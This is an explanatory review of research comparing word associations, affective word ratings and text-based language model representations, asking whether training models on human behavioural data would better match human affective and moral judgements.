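# Training language models on word associations and other human behavioural data to match human affective and moral judgements

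## What are free associations, word ratings and alignment?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from written text. Psychologists collect other data on what words mean to people. They have asked volunteers what a word brings to mind since the nineteenth century, and have had people rate words on scales, such as unpleasant to pleasant, since the 1950s. In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) found that word associations carry some information about feeling, agency and morality that text-based representations miss. They suggested that language models trained on such data could match people more closely on those dimensions. Other researchers have trained models on word ratings, moral judgements and people's responses in experiments.

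Success is harder to define than it sounds, because a model can hold information that never appears in its answers, and it can match people where doing so is a bad idea.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the network processes text from the web, books and other sources. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting "base" model continues text fluently, but it is a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with another question.

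Supervised fine-tuning trains this finished model further on examples of the desired output. Developers collect prompts, each with a good answer, and run much the same next-word procedure on the answers. The examples can be anything in the form of a prompt and an answer, so a researcher can write a prompt that asks which words *cold* brings to mind and use the words that real people gave as the answer.

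Most chat models then go through preference training. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a widely used way of moving outputs towards what people prefer. Human behaviour therefore already shapes ordinary chatbots, and Hussain and colleagues present their proposal as an extension of this practice. But the added data would be of a different sort. Unlike a preference rating, which expresses approval of a whole answer, a word association concerns one word and expresses no approval.

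### Free associations

In a free-association task, a participant sees a cue word and gives the first words that come to mind, called responses. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) shows a trial in which a participant's first two responses to the cue *Kälte* (cold) are *Nässe* (wetness) and *Winter*. Much of the method's appeal is that there is no right answer and that participants, unlike writers, aren't choosing words to get something across to a reader.

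The largest collection comes from Small World of Words (SWOW), a volunteer project that runs the same task online in 20 languages. Participants give some personal details and then respond to 14 to 18 cues with up to three words each. They can skip a cue they don't know, or move on if they can't think of more words after the first or second. The second and third responses are useful for cues that have one dominant associate. For *brewery*, 85% of English first responses were *beer*, so a single response per person would have recorded little else.

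The Small World of Words download page, *Research resources*, offers English data for 12,292 cues and Dutch data for 12,571, both with 100 participants per cue. The processed Mandarin release has 10,024 cues and the German one 5,877, both with 55 participants per cue. Rioplatense Spanish, the variety of Argentina and Uruguay, has 70 participants per cue, and a small Slovenian set covers 1,000 cues with about 20 each. The English file holds roughly 3.6 million responses, which is a lot for psychology but very little compared with the text used to pre-train a language model. The licence also rules out commercial use without permission, which would matter to a company wanting to train on the data.

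The participants are self-selected volunteers and don't represent the general population. Women make up 62% of the English participants and 71% of the German ones. Of the German participants who stated their education, 65% had a higher-education degree, compared with 33% of adults in Germany. The "human associations" in this literature are usually those of educated people who like taking part in online studies about words.

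To compare associations with a language model, researchers turn them into word vectors, lists of numbers in which words that people respond to alike get similar lists. Aeschbach and colleagues start from a table with one row per cue and one column for each distinct response, 85,227 columns in German, and count how often each response followed each cue. They then reweight the counts by positive pointwise mutual information:

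PPMI(cue, response) = max(0, log [ p(response | cue) / p(response) ])

The fraction compares how often a response follows this cue with how often it occurs overall. *Money* is the most frequent response in both English and German, so its appearance after any one cue carries little information, and the formula gives it little weight. Finally, singular value decomposition reduces the table to 300 columns while keeping as much of its pattern as possible. Each row is then a word vector. Text-based vectors come from applying similar arithmetic, or small neural networks, to words that occur near one another in text.

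### Valence, arousal and dominance

Ratings take a more direct route. In work published in 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words between opposites such as heavy and light, good and bad, or strong and weak. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many overlapping ones. Three stood out: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). James Russell later found much the same structure in words for emotions. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, treats the two sets of names as labels for similar dimensions, which gives the three affective dimensions in use today:

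- **Valence**, from evaluation, is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. *Banquet* is higher than *funeral*.
- **Arousal**, from activity, is how calming or exciting a word is. *Nervous* is higher than *lazy*.
- **Dominance**, from potency, is how much a person feels in control of, or controlled by, what a word names. *Fight* is higher than *delicate*.

A published table of such measurements is called a norm. For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) paid people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate about 350 words each on one dimension. Raters used a nine-point scale and were asked to report how they felt while reading each word, quickly and on first reaction. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings, and the published value is their average. In about 9% of the completed lists, the ratings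 ran opposite to everyone else's; for example, a rater might report that *jail* made them very happy. The researchers assumed these raters had misread the scale, so they reversed the ratings in those lists.

Other studies label the points on the rating scale with the Self-Assessment Manikin, a row of cartoon figures, instead of words. For dominance, the figure grows from tiny to huge. Hinojosa, Rincón-Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *The Madrid Affective Database for Spanish (MADS)*, used it to collect dominance ratings for 875 emotional words. Mohammad asked raters of the roughly 35,000 terms new to Mohammad's lexicon to judge which feelings a word "is often associated with", and to choose the options that most English speakers would agree with. These raters were therefore guessing at shared opinion, whereas Warriner's raters reported their own feelings.

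Researchers usually check how reliable the average ratings are by measuring split-half reliability. They randomly divide each word's raters into two groups, average each group's ratings and correlate the two sets of averages. A correlation (r) ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two lists rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

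| Norms | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues, English | .91 | .69 | .77 |
| Hinojosa and colleagues, Spanish | .94 | .89 | .89 |
| Mohammad, English | .99 | .98 | .96 |

Dominance is noisier than valence in all three, though in Warriner's data arousal is noisier still. Mohammad's reliability figures are the highest despite only about eight raters per word. Excluding everyone who scored below 80% on check questions probably helped. Asking raters what most speakers would say probably helped too, since people should agree on that more readily than on what they themselves feel. The higher reliability therefore does not make Mohammad's ratings the better record of feeling.

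The three dimensions are also less independent than the theory implies. Warriner and colleagues found that words that made people happier also made them feel more in control, in a roughly linear relationship, so they doubted that the dimensions are truly separate. Arousal followed a U-shape, with very pleasant and very unpleasant words both more exciting than neutral ones. In the Spanish data, dominance had no linear relationship with valence (r = .03) but correlated strongly with arousal (r = .65), and it rose with ratings of fear and anger. That is odd if participants were reporting how in control they felt, and some may have rated the power of the thing named instead. Mohammad's instructions encourage that reading by giving *tyrant* as an example of a word that is negative and strong, although a reader who pictures a tyrant may feel powerless. A claim that a model has improved "on dominance"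 therefore depends a good deal on which norm the researchers used, and part of the gain may be a gain on valence or arousal.

### Agency, social life and morality

Two further groups of ratings matter here. The agency-related dimensions measure how much a word concerns goals, needs and drives, or bodily action. For example, *hunger* should score high for needs and *kick* for action. "Agency" here is the psychological term and does not refer to AI agents. The social-moral dimensions measure how relevant a word is to social life and to right and wrong.

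In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) reproduce the scales in a form they gave to language models. For morality, raters mark from 1 to 7 how much they relate a word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior". The human ratings come from 328 people and cover only 750 nouns. For socialness, raters judge whether a word refers to something like a social role, an interaction, an institution or a value. These ratings come from 605 people and cover 8,387 words.

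These scales measure only relevance, so *murder* and *honesty* should both score high on morality. A system that predicts the ratings well has learnt which words relate to morality, but it may not have learnt which acts people condemn. The same limit applies to the Polish ratings in *The Words of Affectivity* (Grzybowski, Wyczesany and colleagues, 2021), for which 195 students judged whether each of 400 adjectives evaluates a person's competence, morality or both. A separate valence scale measured whether the adjective was a compliment.

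For the content of moral judgement, researchers often turn to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. It sorts moral concerns into five foundations, each with a virtue and a matching vice:

- **Care** (against harm): compassion for those who suffer and protection of the weak.
- **Fairness** (against cheating): justice, rights and giving people their due.
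- **Loyalty** (against betrayal): standing by one's family, group or nation.
- **Authority** (against subversion): respect for legitimate leaders, rules and traditions.
- **Sanctity** (against degradation): keeping body and spirit from what seems impure or disgusting.

Psychologists dispute whether five is the right number of foundations. The scheme has spread anyway, partly because it comes with moral dictionaries, which sort words by foundation and make the scheme easy to apply to language.

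### Measuring agreement

The simplest test of a model against a norm is to ask it for ratings and correlate them with the human averages. Word vectors give no ratings, so researchers fit a formula that predicts the rating from the numbers in the vector. Aeschbach and colleagues fit theirs on 80% of the words and test it on the other 20%. Holding words out is essential. With 300 numbers per word and only a thousand or so rated words, a formula can fit the words it has seen largely by luck. The score on the held-out words is the variance explained:

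R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the formula did no better than giving every word the average rating, and a worse formula can score below 0. A high score shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the vectors. Only a separate test can show whether a language model uses such information when it answers a question.

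Noise in the ratings limits how well any model can predict them, because no model can anticipate who happened to rate a word. In standard measurement theory, the highest expected R² equals the reliability of the average ratings. If Warriner's split-half reliability of .69 for arousal is taken at face value, an R² of .60 would be close to the best possible, while the same R² for valence would leave much of the predictable variation unexplained. The .69 may be too low, since each half contains only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), corrects for this and would raise it to about .82. The Spanish dominance figure in the table above already includes the correction. With or without it, raw R² scores on different dimensions are not directly comparable.

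Comparing two sets of vectors with each other requires a different method. The 300 numbers from word associations and the several thousand inside a language model have no common meaning, so they cannot be matched column by column. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, instead measures which words are close to each other within each system, then checks whether the two systems agree.

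This example uses invented data for three words, *kitten*, *tiger* and *blanket*. People responded to *kitten* with *soft* 4 times and *animal* 3 times, to *tiger* with *animal* 3 times and *danger* 4 times, and to *blanket* with *soft* 5 times. With the counts in the order soft, animal, danger, the vectors are (4, 3, 0) for *kitten*, (0, 3, 4) for *tiger* and (5, 0, 0) for *blanket*. The cosine similarity of two words is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. All three vectors have length 5, so the similarity of *kitten* and *blanket* is (4 × 5) / 25 = .80. The fourth column gives similarities from text-based vectors, which are also invented.

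| Pair | From associations | Rank | From text | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitten–blanket | .80 | 1 | .40 | 2 |
| kitten–tiger | .36 | 2 | .70 | 1 |
| tiger–blanket | .00 | 3 | .10 | 3 |

RSA correlates the two columns of similarities. Hussain and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares only ranks. The ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2, and for three pairs the formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = .50. *Tiger* and *blanket* are furthest apart in both systems. The systems differ on *kitten*, which is near soft things in the associations and near other animals in the text. A real analysis does the same with far more words, and 1,000 words make 499,500 pairs.

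### Senses of alignment

RSA is one way to measure representational alignment, which is how far a model and people agree on which things are similar. Response alignment is how closely a model's answers or ratings match people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who call the latter behavioural alignment, point out that identical outputs can come from very different internal processes, much as two sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps. A model might rate *funeral* as people do because its training data included published norms, even though it represents words quite differently. It might also represent words much as people do but convert those representations into ratings badly. General ability is only a partial guide to representational alignment. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models with high scores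 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, tended to have more human-like representations, but base models' representations were often less human-like than their scores would suggest.

AI research usually uses "alignment" in other senses. By one common definition, used in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) divides the field into behavioural and representational approaches, but its "representational" category covers any work on a model's internal activations, whether or not that work involves a comparison with people. Developers also call a model "aligned" if it has been through fine-tuning and preference training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses the word this way, and cites a 2025 study by Suh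 and colleagues in which aligned models were far worse than base models at predicting people's opinions when given no examples. This training can therefore make a model match people's answers less closely.

Whether a model should agree with people is a separate, normative question. Warriner and colleagues found that men reported happier feelings about weapons than women did, and that raters felt negatively about *police officer* and positively about *firefighter*. A model with perfect response alignment would reproduce the contrast between the two jobs. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents wants that, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a career in the police has less reason to want it, however highly the model's ratings correlate with the norms.

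## What do word associations record that text leaves out?

Researchers usually measure how people feel about a word such as *firefighter* by asking about twenty people to rate it. They can also estimate its rating from the ratings of other words that bring similar things to mind. These estimates are close to the real ratings, so free associations must carry information about feeling. Text may carry the same information, so psychologists have also predicted the ratings from text and compared the results.

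### Predicting ratings from neighbouring words

The simplest method is k-nearest neighbours. For each target word, the researcher finds the k words with the most similar associations and averages their published ratings to estimate the target's rating. The researcher leaves the target's own rating out of the average and uses it to check the estimate. Because only some words need ratings, researchers have used the method to extend Dutch norms from about 4,300 words to 14,000.

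Suppose that k is 3 and the target is *victory*, which people rated 7.8 for valence on average, on a nine-point scale. The table shows its three nearest neighbours by association and by text. All the neighbours and numbers are invented.

| Neighbour by association | Valence | Neighbour by text | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | 8.0 | win | 8.0 |
| champion | 7.5 | battle | 3.1 |
| medal | 7.3 | defeat | 2.7 |
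| **Estimate for *victory*** | **7.6** | **Estimate for *victory*** | **4.6** |

The estimate from associations is off by 0.2 and the estimate from text by 3.2. The text neighbours still make sense, because match reports and election coverage use *victory* and *defeat* in nearly identical sentences. A method that compares words by their surroundings therefore puts them close together.

Associations can link opposites too, but many are plainly evaluative. Aeschbach and colleagues list the most frequent responses in six of the Small World of Words languages, and the Dutch top ten includes *pijn* (pain), *lekker* (tasty) and *mooi* (beautiful). If two cues both prompt *pijn*, that shared response makes their vectors more similar, even if writers never use the two words in similar sentences.

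Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Lexical Norms*, ran the comparison on 2,831 Dutch words. The associations came from the Dutch Small World of Words, and the text vectors came from 79 million words of newspapers, magazines, web pages and film subtitles. The vectors recorded which words occurred together in grammatical relations such as subject and object. The researchers tried many values of k between 1 and 100 and reported the best result for each source.

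| Rating | Correlation with people, from associations | Correlation with people, from text | Associations' errors explained by text | Text's errors explained by associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .91 | .78 | 2% | 22% |
| Arousal | .84 | .73 | 3% | 18% |
| Dominance | .84 | .66 | 2% | 26% |
| Age of acquisition | .71 | .64 | 8% | 17% |
| Concreteness | .87 | .87 | 6% | 6% |

Age of acquisition is people's estimate of how old they were when they learnt a word, and concreteness is the extent to which a word names something they can perceive. Associations predicted the three affective ratings better than text did at every value of k, so the choice of k does not explain the gap. The last two columns show how much of the variation in one source's errors the other source could explain. For the affective ratings, associations explained about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in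 text's errors, but text explained almost none of the variation in the associations' errors. These text vectors therefore held little affective information that the associations lacked.

The method also doesn't need many ratings to start from. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues describe earlier work in which a related method used the ratings of 200 Dutch words to predict those of the remaining 3,500. Its predictions of valence correlated at .89 with people's ratings.

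Vankrunkelsven and colleagues call the English and Dutch results virtually identical after correction for noise in the ratings. The English ratings, which came from Warriner and colleagues, are noisier than the Dutch ones, and this lowered the uncorrected English correlations. Over 8,770 words, they were .86 for valence, .69 for arousal and .75 for dominance. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For arousal, with a reliability of .69, this gives .69 / √.69 = .83. The corrected correlations for valence, arousal and dominance were .91, .83 and .85 in English, and .92, .85 and .86 in Dutch.

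That match looks slightly closer than it is, because the Dutch reliabilities already include the Spearman–Brown adjustment for splitting the raters into halves and the English ones apparently don't. Adjusting the English reliabilities would lower the corrected English figures to about .88, .76 and .80. These are still high, and the broader finding holds in both languages.

A more serious weakness is the text used for comparison. Its 79 million words are very few by later standards. For English, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues built no text model and instead compared their correlations with those published by other researchers. On about 950 words from an older norm, for instance, associations reached a correlation of .92 for valence, while a 2012 study by Bestgen and Vincze had reached .71 from text. That gap could reflect what text leaves out or what an early text model failed to extract.

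### Adding feelings to text

If text vectors lack affective information, adding it should bring them closer to human judgements, while adding it to association vectors should change little. De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues tested this prediction in *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (2021). They showed people three words at a time and asked which two were most related in meaning. Forty people judged 100 concrete triads, such as *falcon*, *flamingo* and *penguin*, and another forty judged 100 abstract ones, such as *bliss*, *madness* and *paranoia*.

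The text vectors came from word2vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their surroundings, trained here on 2.16 billion words. The affective information was only nine numbers per word: valence, arousal and dominance rated by men, the same three rated by women, and three more from an earlier version of Mohammad's lexicon. The researchers added these numbers to each word's vector and chose the weight on them that made the model's preferences best match people's choices. The table gives the correlation between each model's preferences and people's.

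| Triads | Vectors | Alone | With affective ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Text | .62 | .74 |
| Abstract | Associations | .82 | .82 |
| Concrete | Text | .64 | .68 |
| Concrete | Associations | .76 | .78 |

Adding nine numbers to the text vectors raised their score on abstract words by .12, but adding them to the association vectors made no difference. Alone, the nine numbers scored .51. The association vectors did improve when the researchers added information they lacked, as features that an image-recognition network extracted from photographs raised their score on concrete triads from .76 to .81. This suggests that their score on abstract words did not stay the same merely for lack of room to improve, although split-half reliability capped it at about .90.

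More text did not close the gap on abstract words. De Deyne and colleagues repeated the test with two sets of published GloVe vectors, which are built from counts of how often words occur together. The larger set, trained on 840 billion words, did better than word2vec on concrete triads but worse on abstract ones, and adding the affective ratings still improved its abstract score by .17.

The pattern was less clear-cut in existing collections of similarity judgements. For the abstract pairs in one collection, SimLex-999, adding affective ratings raised the text vectors' score from .43 to .64 and the association vectors' score from .67 to .74. For abstract verbs in SimVerb-3500, the scores rose by .19 and .04, respectively. So associations don't hold all the affective information that people use to compare words, but they hold much more of it than these text vectors do.

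In a third collection, MTURK-771, the ratings made almost no difference to either kind of vector, perhaps because 92% of its words had middling valence. They also made almost no difference in collections of mainly concrete words. Text therefore seems to fall short mainly on abstract words that are pleasant or unpleasant, such as the names of emotions and attitudes.

### The psychNorms study

These experiments covered a handful of ratings and one or two sources of text. Hussain, Mata, Newell and Wulff wanted a broader picture. They presented a first version as a conference abstract in *Humanizing Language Models* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024), then published the full analysis with the psychNorms collection. They built the collection by screening 3,056 articles and adding norms from two existing sources, for a total of 292 norms in 27 categories. Some categories, such as valence and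 concreteness, are familiar from earlier work. Others measure how quickly people recognise a word, how often it occurs or how much it concerns goals and needs.

They compared 26 sets of word vectors, ten from text, ten from behaviour and six from the brain:

- **Text:** mostly well-known vectors such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText, made from web pages, news, Wikipedia, subtitles or Twitter. FastText is a relative of word2vec, and some versions of it also use parts of words.
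- **Behaviour:** five sets made from free associations, and others made from similarity judgements, lists of features, choices of the odd one out among three pictures, and ratings of sensory and bodily experience.
- **Brain:** scans, scalp electrodes and recordings from single neurons, collected while people read or listened to sentences. Eye movements during reading went into this group too.

The researchers first ran the representational similarity analysis illustrated by the kitten-and-tiger example. For every pair of vector sets, they correlated the word similarities from one set with those from the other. The table gives the average correlations within and between the three groups.

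| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | .41 | .20 | .09 |
| **Behaviour** | .20 | .22 | .03 |
| **Brain** | .09 | .03 | .12 |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters more than the algorithm that turns it into vectors. Their best evidence comes from finding the three most similar sets for each set of vectors. For sets built from behavioural data, 93% of these matches were also built from behavioural data, and for sets built from text, 97% were also built from text.

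On average, the behaviour sets resembled one another hardly more than they resembled text (.22 against .20), so a result for free associations need not apply to odd-one-out choices. A low correlation can also reflect either different information or noise, and the similarity analysis can't distinguish between them. The brain data are probably noisy, since they barely correlated even with each other.

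To find out what the vectors contain, the researchers trained probes, simple formulas that predict a norm from the numbers in a vector. Each probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results. The method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(actual − predicted)² + α Σ(weight)²

The second term penalises large weights, which helps to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training words. Choosing the penalty α that works best on the test words would inflate the score, so the researchers used nested cross-validation. They split the rated words into five parts and held one out. Using only the other four, they tried values of α from 0.00001 to 100,000, kept the best and fitted the weights. They then predicted the ratings of the held-out words, and repeated the process until each part had been held out once. For norms that sort words into classes, such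 as parts of speech, they used a classifier and a comparable score.

They kept the probes linear because a more flexible formula might derive the rating by combining scattered clues, so its success would be weaker evidence of what information is readily available in the vector.

Text did better overall, with a median variance explained (R²) of .38, compared with .22 for behaviour and −.04 for the brain data, which is slightly worse than guessing the average rating every time. Hussain and colleagues warn against reading much into the brain result, because the recordings covered few words and came from people processing whole sentences. Scores for the behaviour sets varied widely, with the middle half between .08 and .36. The behaviour sets were also built from far less data, and a smaller vocabulary gives the probe fewer words to learn from.

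The best behaviour vectors nevertheless beat the best text vectors on some categories. They led by .15 for dominance, .09 for motor norms (how much a word concerns bodily action), .08 for both arousal and goals/needs, and .07 for valence. Text vectors led by larger margins on other categories, including .27 for age of acquisition and .19 for familiarity.

These leads are smaller than the Dutch results would suggest. Squaring the Dutch correlations gives a rough equivalent of R², and on that measure associations led text by about .22 on valence, .17 on arousal and .27 on dominance. Against the best text vectors in psychNorms, the lead was at most about half as large on each. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in language, method and the reliability of their ratings, but a smaller lead is what one would expect if weak text models caused part of the original gap. However, using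 much more text did not help on the abstract triads, which is evidence against that explanation.

### Associations against more text

Comparing the best set from each group is flawed because the sets covered different words, so their probes learnt from different examples. The behaviour group also included ratings of bodily experience, which might easily predict motor norms. Even if associations did better in a fair comparison, they might not add anything to text, since one source can record the same information more clearly than another.

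Hussain and colleagues' decisive test dealt with all three problems. They took the two best sets of text vectors (word2vec from Google News and fastText from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages) and the best set of behaviour vectors, from the Small World of Words associations. They kept only the words that appeared in all three sets. Then they joined vectors from two sets end to end, so that a probe could use both at once, and compared pairing text with associations against pairing the two text sets.

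The second combination is the control. Adding any set of vectors usually improves a prediction, because the probe has more numbers to work with and the errors of two imperfect sources partly cancel. A combination gave the best predictions on every norm. If associations were only another noisy copy of the information in text, a second set of text vectors should have helped about as much.

The table gives the difference between the two combinations. A positive number means that adding associations explained more variance than adding more text.

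| Norm category | Difference in R² |
|---|---|
| Dominance | +.08 |
| Arousal | +.07 |
| Valence | +.05 |
| Emotion | +.04 |
| Goals/needs | +.04 |
| Motor | +.03 |
| Social/moral | +.03 |
| Age of acquisition | −.04 |
| Familiarity | −.04 |
| Frequency | −.04 |
| Semantic diversity | −.04 |
| Visual lexical decision | −.06 |

Semantic diversity is the variety of contexts in which a word appears, and visual lexical decision measures how fast and accurately people tell a written word from a made-up one. All the differences listed were statistically significant (p < .05). With 27 categories, one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance, but chance would not produce a split with feelings, drives and social life on one side and word frequency and related measures on the other. Text with associations did better in 11 of the 27 categories.

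The pattern makes sense because a large collection of text records very well how often and where a word occurs, and people learn common words early and recognise them fast. Even when predicting how people learn and recognise words, a good deal depends on how researchers use the associations. Aeschbach and colleagues counted how often people gave each German word as a response to any cue, instead of using vectors. These counts predicted word recognition speed better than frequencies from film subtitles did in every age group except first-graders, although subtitle frequencies predict unusually badly in German.

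The gains are modest. The largest is .08, for dominance, which means that associations explained eight percentage points more of the variation in ratings than extra text did. psychNorms describes dominance as the degree to which something can be controlled, which differs from how in control a reader feels, so the gain may mix the two. The three affective gains also overlap somewhat because the three dimensions are not independent.

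The social/moral gain is small, and it concerns only how relevant a word is to social life and morality, not what people condemn.

Aeschbach, Mata, Wulff and others later ran a similar analysis in German, with ratings of about 1,000 words for most properties. On average, associations explained .60 of the variance, fastText .67 and the two together .72. The combination explained more than either alone on every norm, which Aeschbach and colleagues take as a sign that associations hold information the text vectors don't encode. That may well be true, but they did not try adding a second set of text vectors instead, the control that made the English result persuasive. In English, adding a second set usually helped too. Two of the researchers also worked on the English study, so the German one is not an independent replication.

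### Is it the feelings or the task?

Associations may also help because people produce them in much the same situation as ratings. In both tasks, people see one word with no sentence around it, settle on a meaning and react quickly. Someone rating *funeral* may think of *sad* and choose a low number, while someone giving an association types *sad*. Writers, by contrast, use words in sentences and for their own purposes, so adding more text does not control for the similarity between the two tasks. Some of the gain might therefore come from that similarity and not from anything missing in text.

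Vankrunkelsven and colleagues raised this objection against their own results. They answered that a shared method should also help with concreteness, since people rate it one word at a time in the same way, but associations had no advantage there. PsychNorms adds some support, because the norms for age of acquisition and familiarity also come from people's judgements of single words, and more text helped with those norms more than associations did.

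This rules out a large, uniform advantage for any data collected from people looking at single words, but not a smaller one. Text records word frequency so well that it has an advantage on familiarity, which could hide a benefit from shared method. The overlap might also be specific to feeling. A gut reaction to a single word could shape both what comes to people's minds and how pleasant they find the word, but matter little when they judge whether it names something they can touch.

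The triad experiment is slightly stronger evidence, because participants chose the most related pair of words instead of rating feelings. Adding the nine affective ratings still improved predictions from the text vectors, but made little difference to predictions from the associations. But both the participants' choices and the affective ratings were judgements of words without context. A stricter test would use associations to predict what people feel while they read whole sentences.

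The shared method helps psychologists who want to estimate missing word ratings, because it improves the estimates. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to train a chatbot, because chatbots rarely deal with words on their own. When a user writes that a funeral was beautiful, the description changes how *funeral* feels, and reactions to the word alone can't be used to measure by how much.

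### From word vectors to language models

The decisive test in Hussain and colleagues' December 2024 study used only static text vectors, an older type that gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. *Bank*, for example, has the same 300 numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A large language model passes each word through dozens of layers, each producing a new vector that depends on the preceding words. It also learns from far more text. The finding that word2vec and fastText miss part of what associations record therefore may not hold for large language models.

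Nobody seems to have published a version of this test that starts with vectors from a language model, then adds associations in one condition and vectors from a second language model in the other. The German study came close, because it included BGE-M3, a more recent model whose vectors depend on context. Association vectors agreed far better than BGE-M3's vectors with people's judgements of how related two words are (average correlation of .73, against .52). But Aeschbach and colleagues used BGE-M3 only for relatedness. When they predicted valence, arousal and the other ratings, the text vectors came from fastText.

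They also gave BGE-M3 each word by itself, which turns out to be a poor way to get at what such a model holds. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained probes for 58 of the psychNorms measures on every layer of ten models. Five were models of the BERT type, which researchers mainly use to represent text, and five were generative models with 14 to 32 billion weights, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They obtained the vectors in three ways:

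- from the word in isolation
- from the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- from 50 web sentences containing the word, by averaging its vectors

They also shuffled the ratings among the words, refitted the probes and subtracted the resulting score from the original one, to guard against probes that succeed by chance.

Context improved the predictions for all 58 measures, and averaging over 50 sentences worked best. The typical gain in R² over isolated words was .106, larger than the biggest gain in the psychNorms test, which was the .08 that associations added for dominance. The two figures come from different models and different sets of norms, so they give only a rough sense of scale. But they show that a careless choice of vectors, such as using those for isolated words, could create a gap between associations and a language model or exaggerate a small one.

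The choice of layer also matters. The last layer, which researchers often use by default, was not the best for any measure in any model. In the generative models, fewer than 1% of the best results came from the last fifth of the layers. Information about frequency peaked in early layers, and information about valence and social meaning peaked later, but still before the last layer. A fair repeat of the psychNorms test would therefore take words in context and use the best layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff did not add associations to their vectors, so their study doesn't show whether any gain would remain.

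Word associations may record information that text leaves out. De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in a poster abstract, *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, that language models learn from rich context, and that it is less clear how well they capture words in isolation. People agree strongly about such words because they can draw on perception, feeling and experience that writers seldom spell out.

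Models' associations offer indirect evidence of what text leaves out. In *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations*, Wulff, Hussain and colleagues compared people's associations with those of models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and found poor agreement on controversial topics such as religion and nationality.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a model can hold information that it doesn't show when asked to free-associate but may show when asked directly. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González Saiz and colleagues, 2025) uses word norms to evaluate language models.

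Hussain and colleagues trained no language model, so their results do not test the proposal to train on associations. They write only that language models trained on extra behavioural data, such as free associations, "could become better-aligned on certain psychological dimensions". Each of their probes learnt from hundreds or thousands of rated words how to turn a vector into, say, a dominance rating, and a chatbot would not have that help. A model fine-tuned on associations learns which words people give in response to a cue, but it is not trained to use the same information when a user asks how a word feels or writes a paragraph containing it.

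## Do current language models already know how words feel to people?

A researcher can ask a chatbot how pleasant the word *funeral* is, without using word vectors. If the chatbot's ratings already match people's as closely as the noise in human ratings allows, word associations can add little, at least to its answers to direct questions. The better models are close to that limit for valence (pleasantness). They are further from it for arousal and apparently for dominance, and their free associations differ from people's in ways that may not show in their ratings.

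### Asking for a rating

The most useful figures are for GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI released in 2024. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), Martínez, Molero and colleagues asked it to rate how reading each of 13,914 English words makes a person feel, from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). The prompt gave three example words for each end of the scale. They used a similar prompt for arousal.

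They multiplied each possible rating by the probability that GPT-4o assigned to it and added up the results. For example, when asked how concrete the phrase *shoot a film* is on a five-point scale, GPT-4o gave 4 a probability of .646 and 3 a probability of .346, with almost nothing on the other ratings, for a weighted average of 3.66. These averages matched people's ratings slightly better than GPT-4o's single most probable rating did.

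The table shows how well GPT-4o's ratings correlated with three human norms, and how well the norms correlated with each other. The Glasgow norms are ratings of about 5,500 words that Scott and colleagues published in 2019. Mohammad's lexicon is the 2018 version.

| Human norm | Valence: GPT-4o | Valence: other human norms | Arousal: GPT-4o | Arousal: other human norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner | .90 | .92 and .86 | .74 | .61 and .68 |
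| Glasgow | .93 | .92 and .90 | .56 | .61 and .54 |
| Mohammad | .87 | .86 and .90 | .81 | .68 and .54 |

GPT-4o's valence ratings agreed with each set of human ratings about as well as the other human sets did. Its arousal ratings agreed with Warriner's and Mohammad's better than any other human set did.

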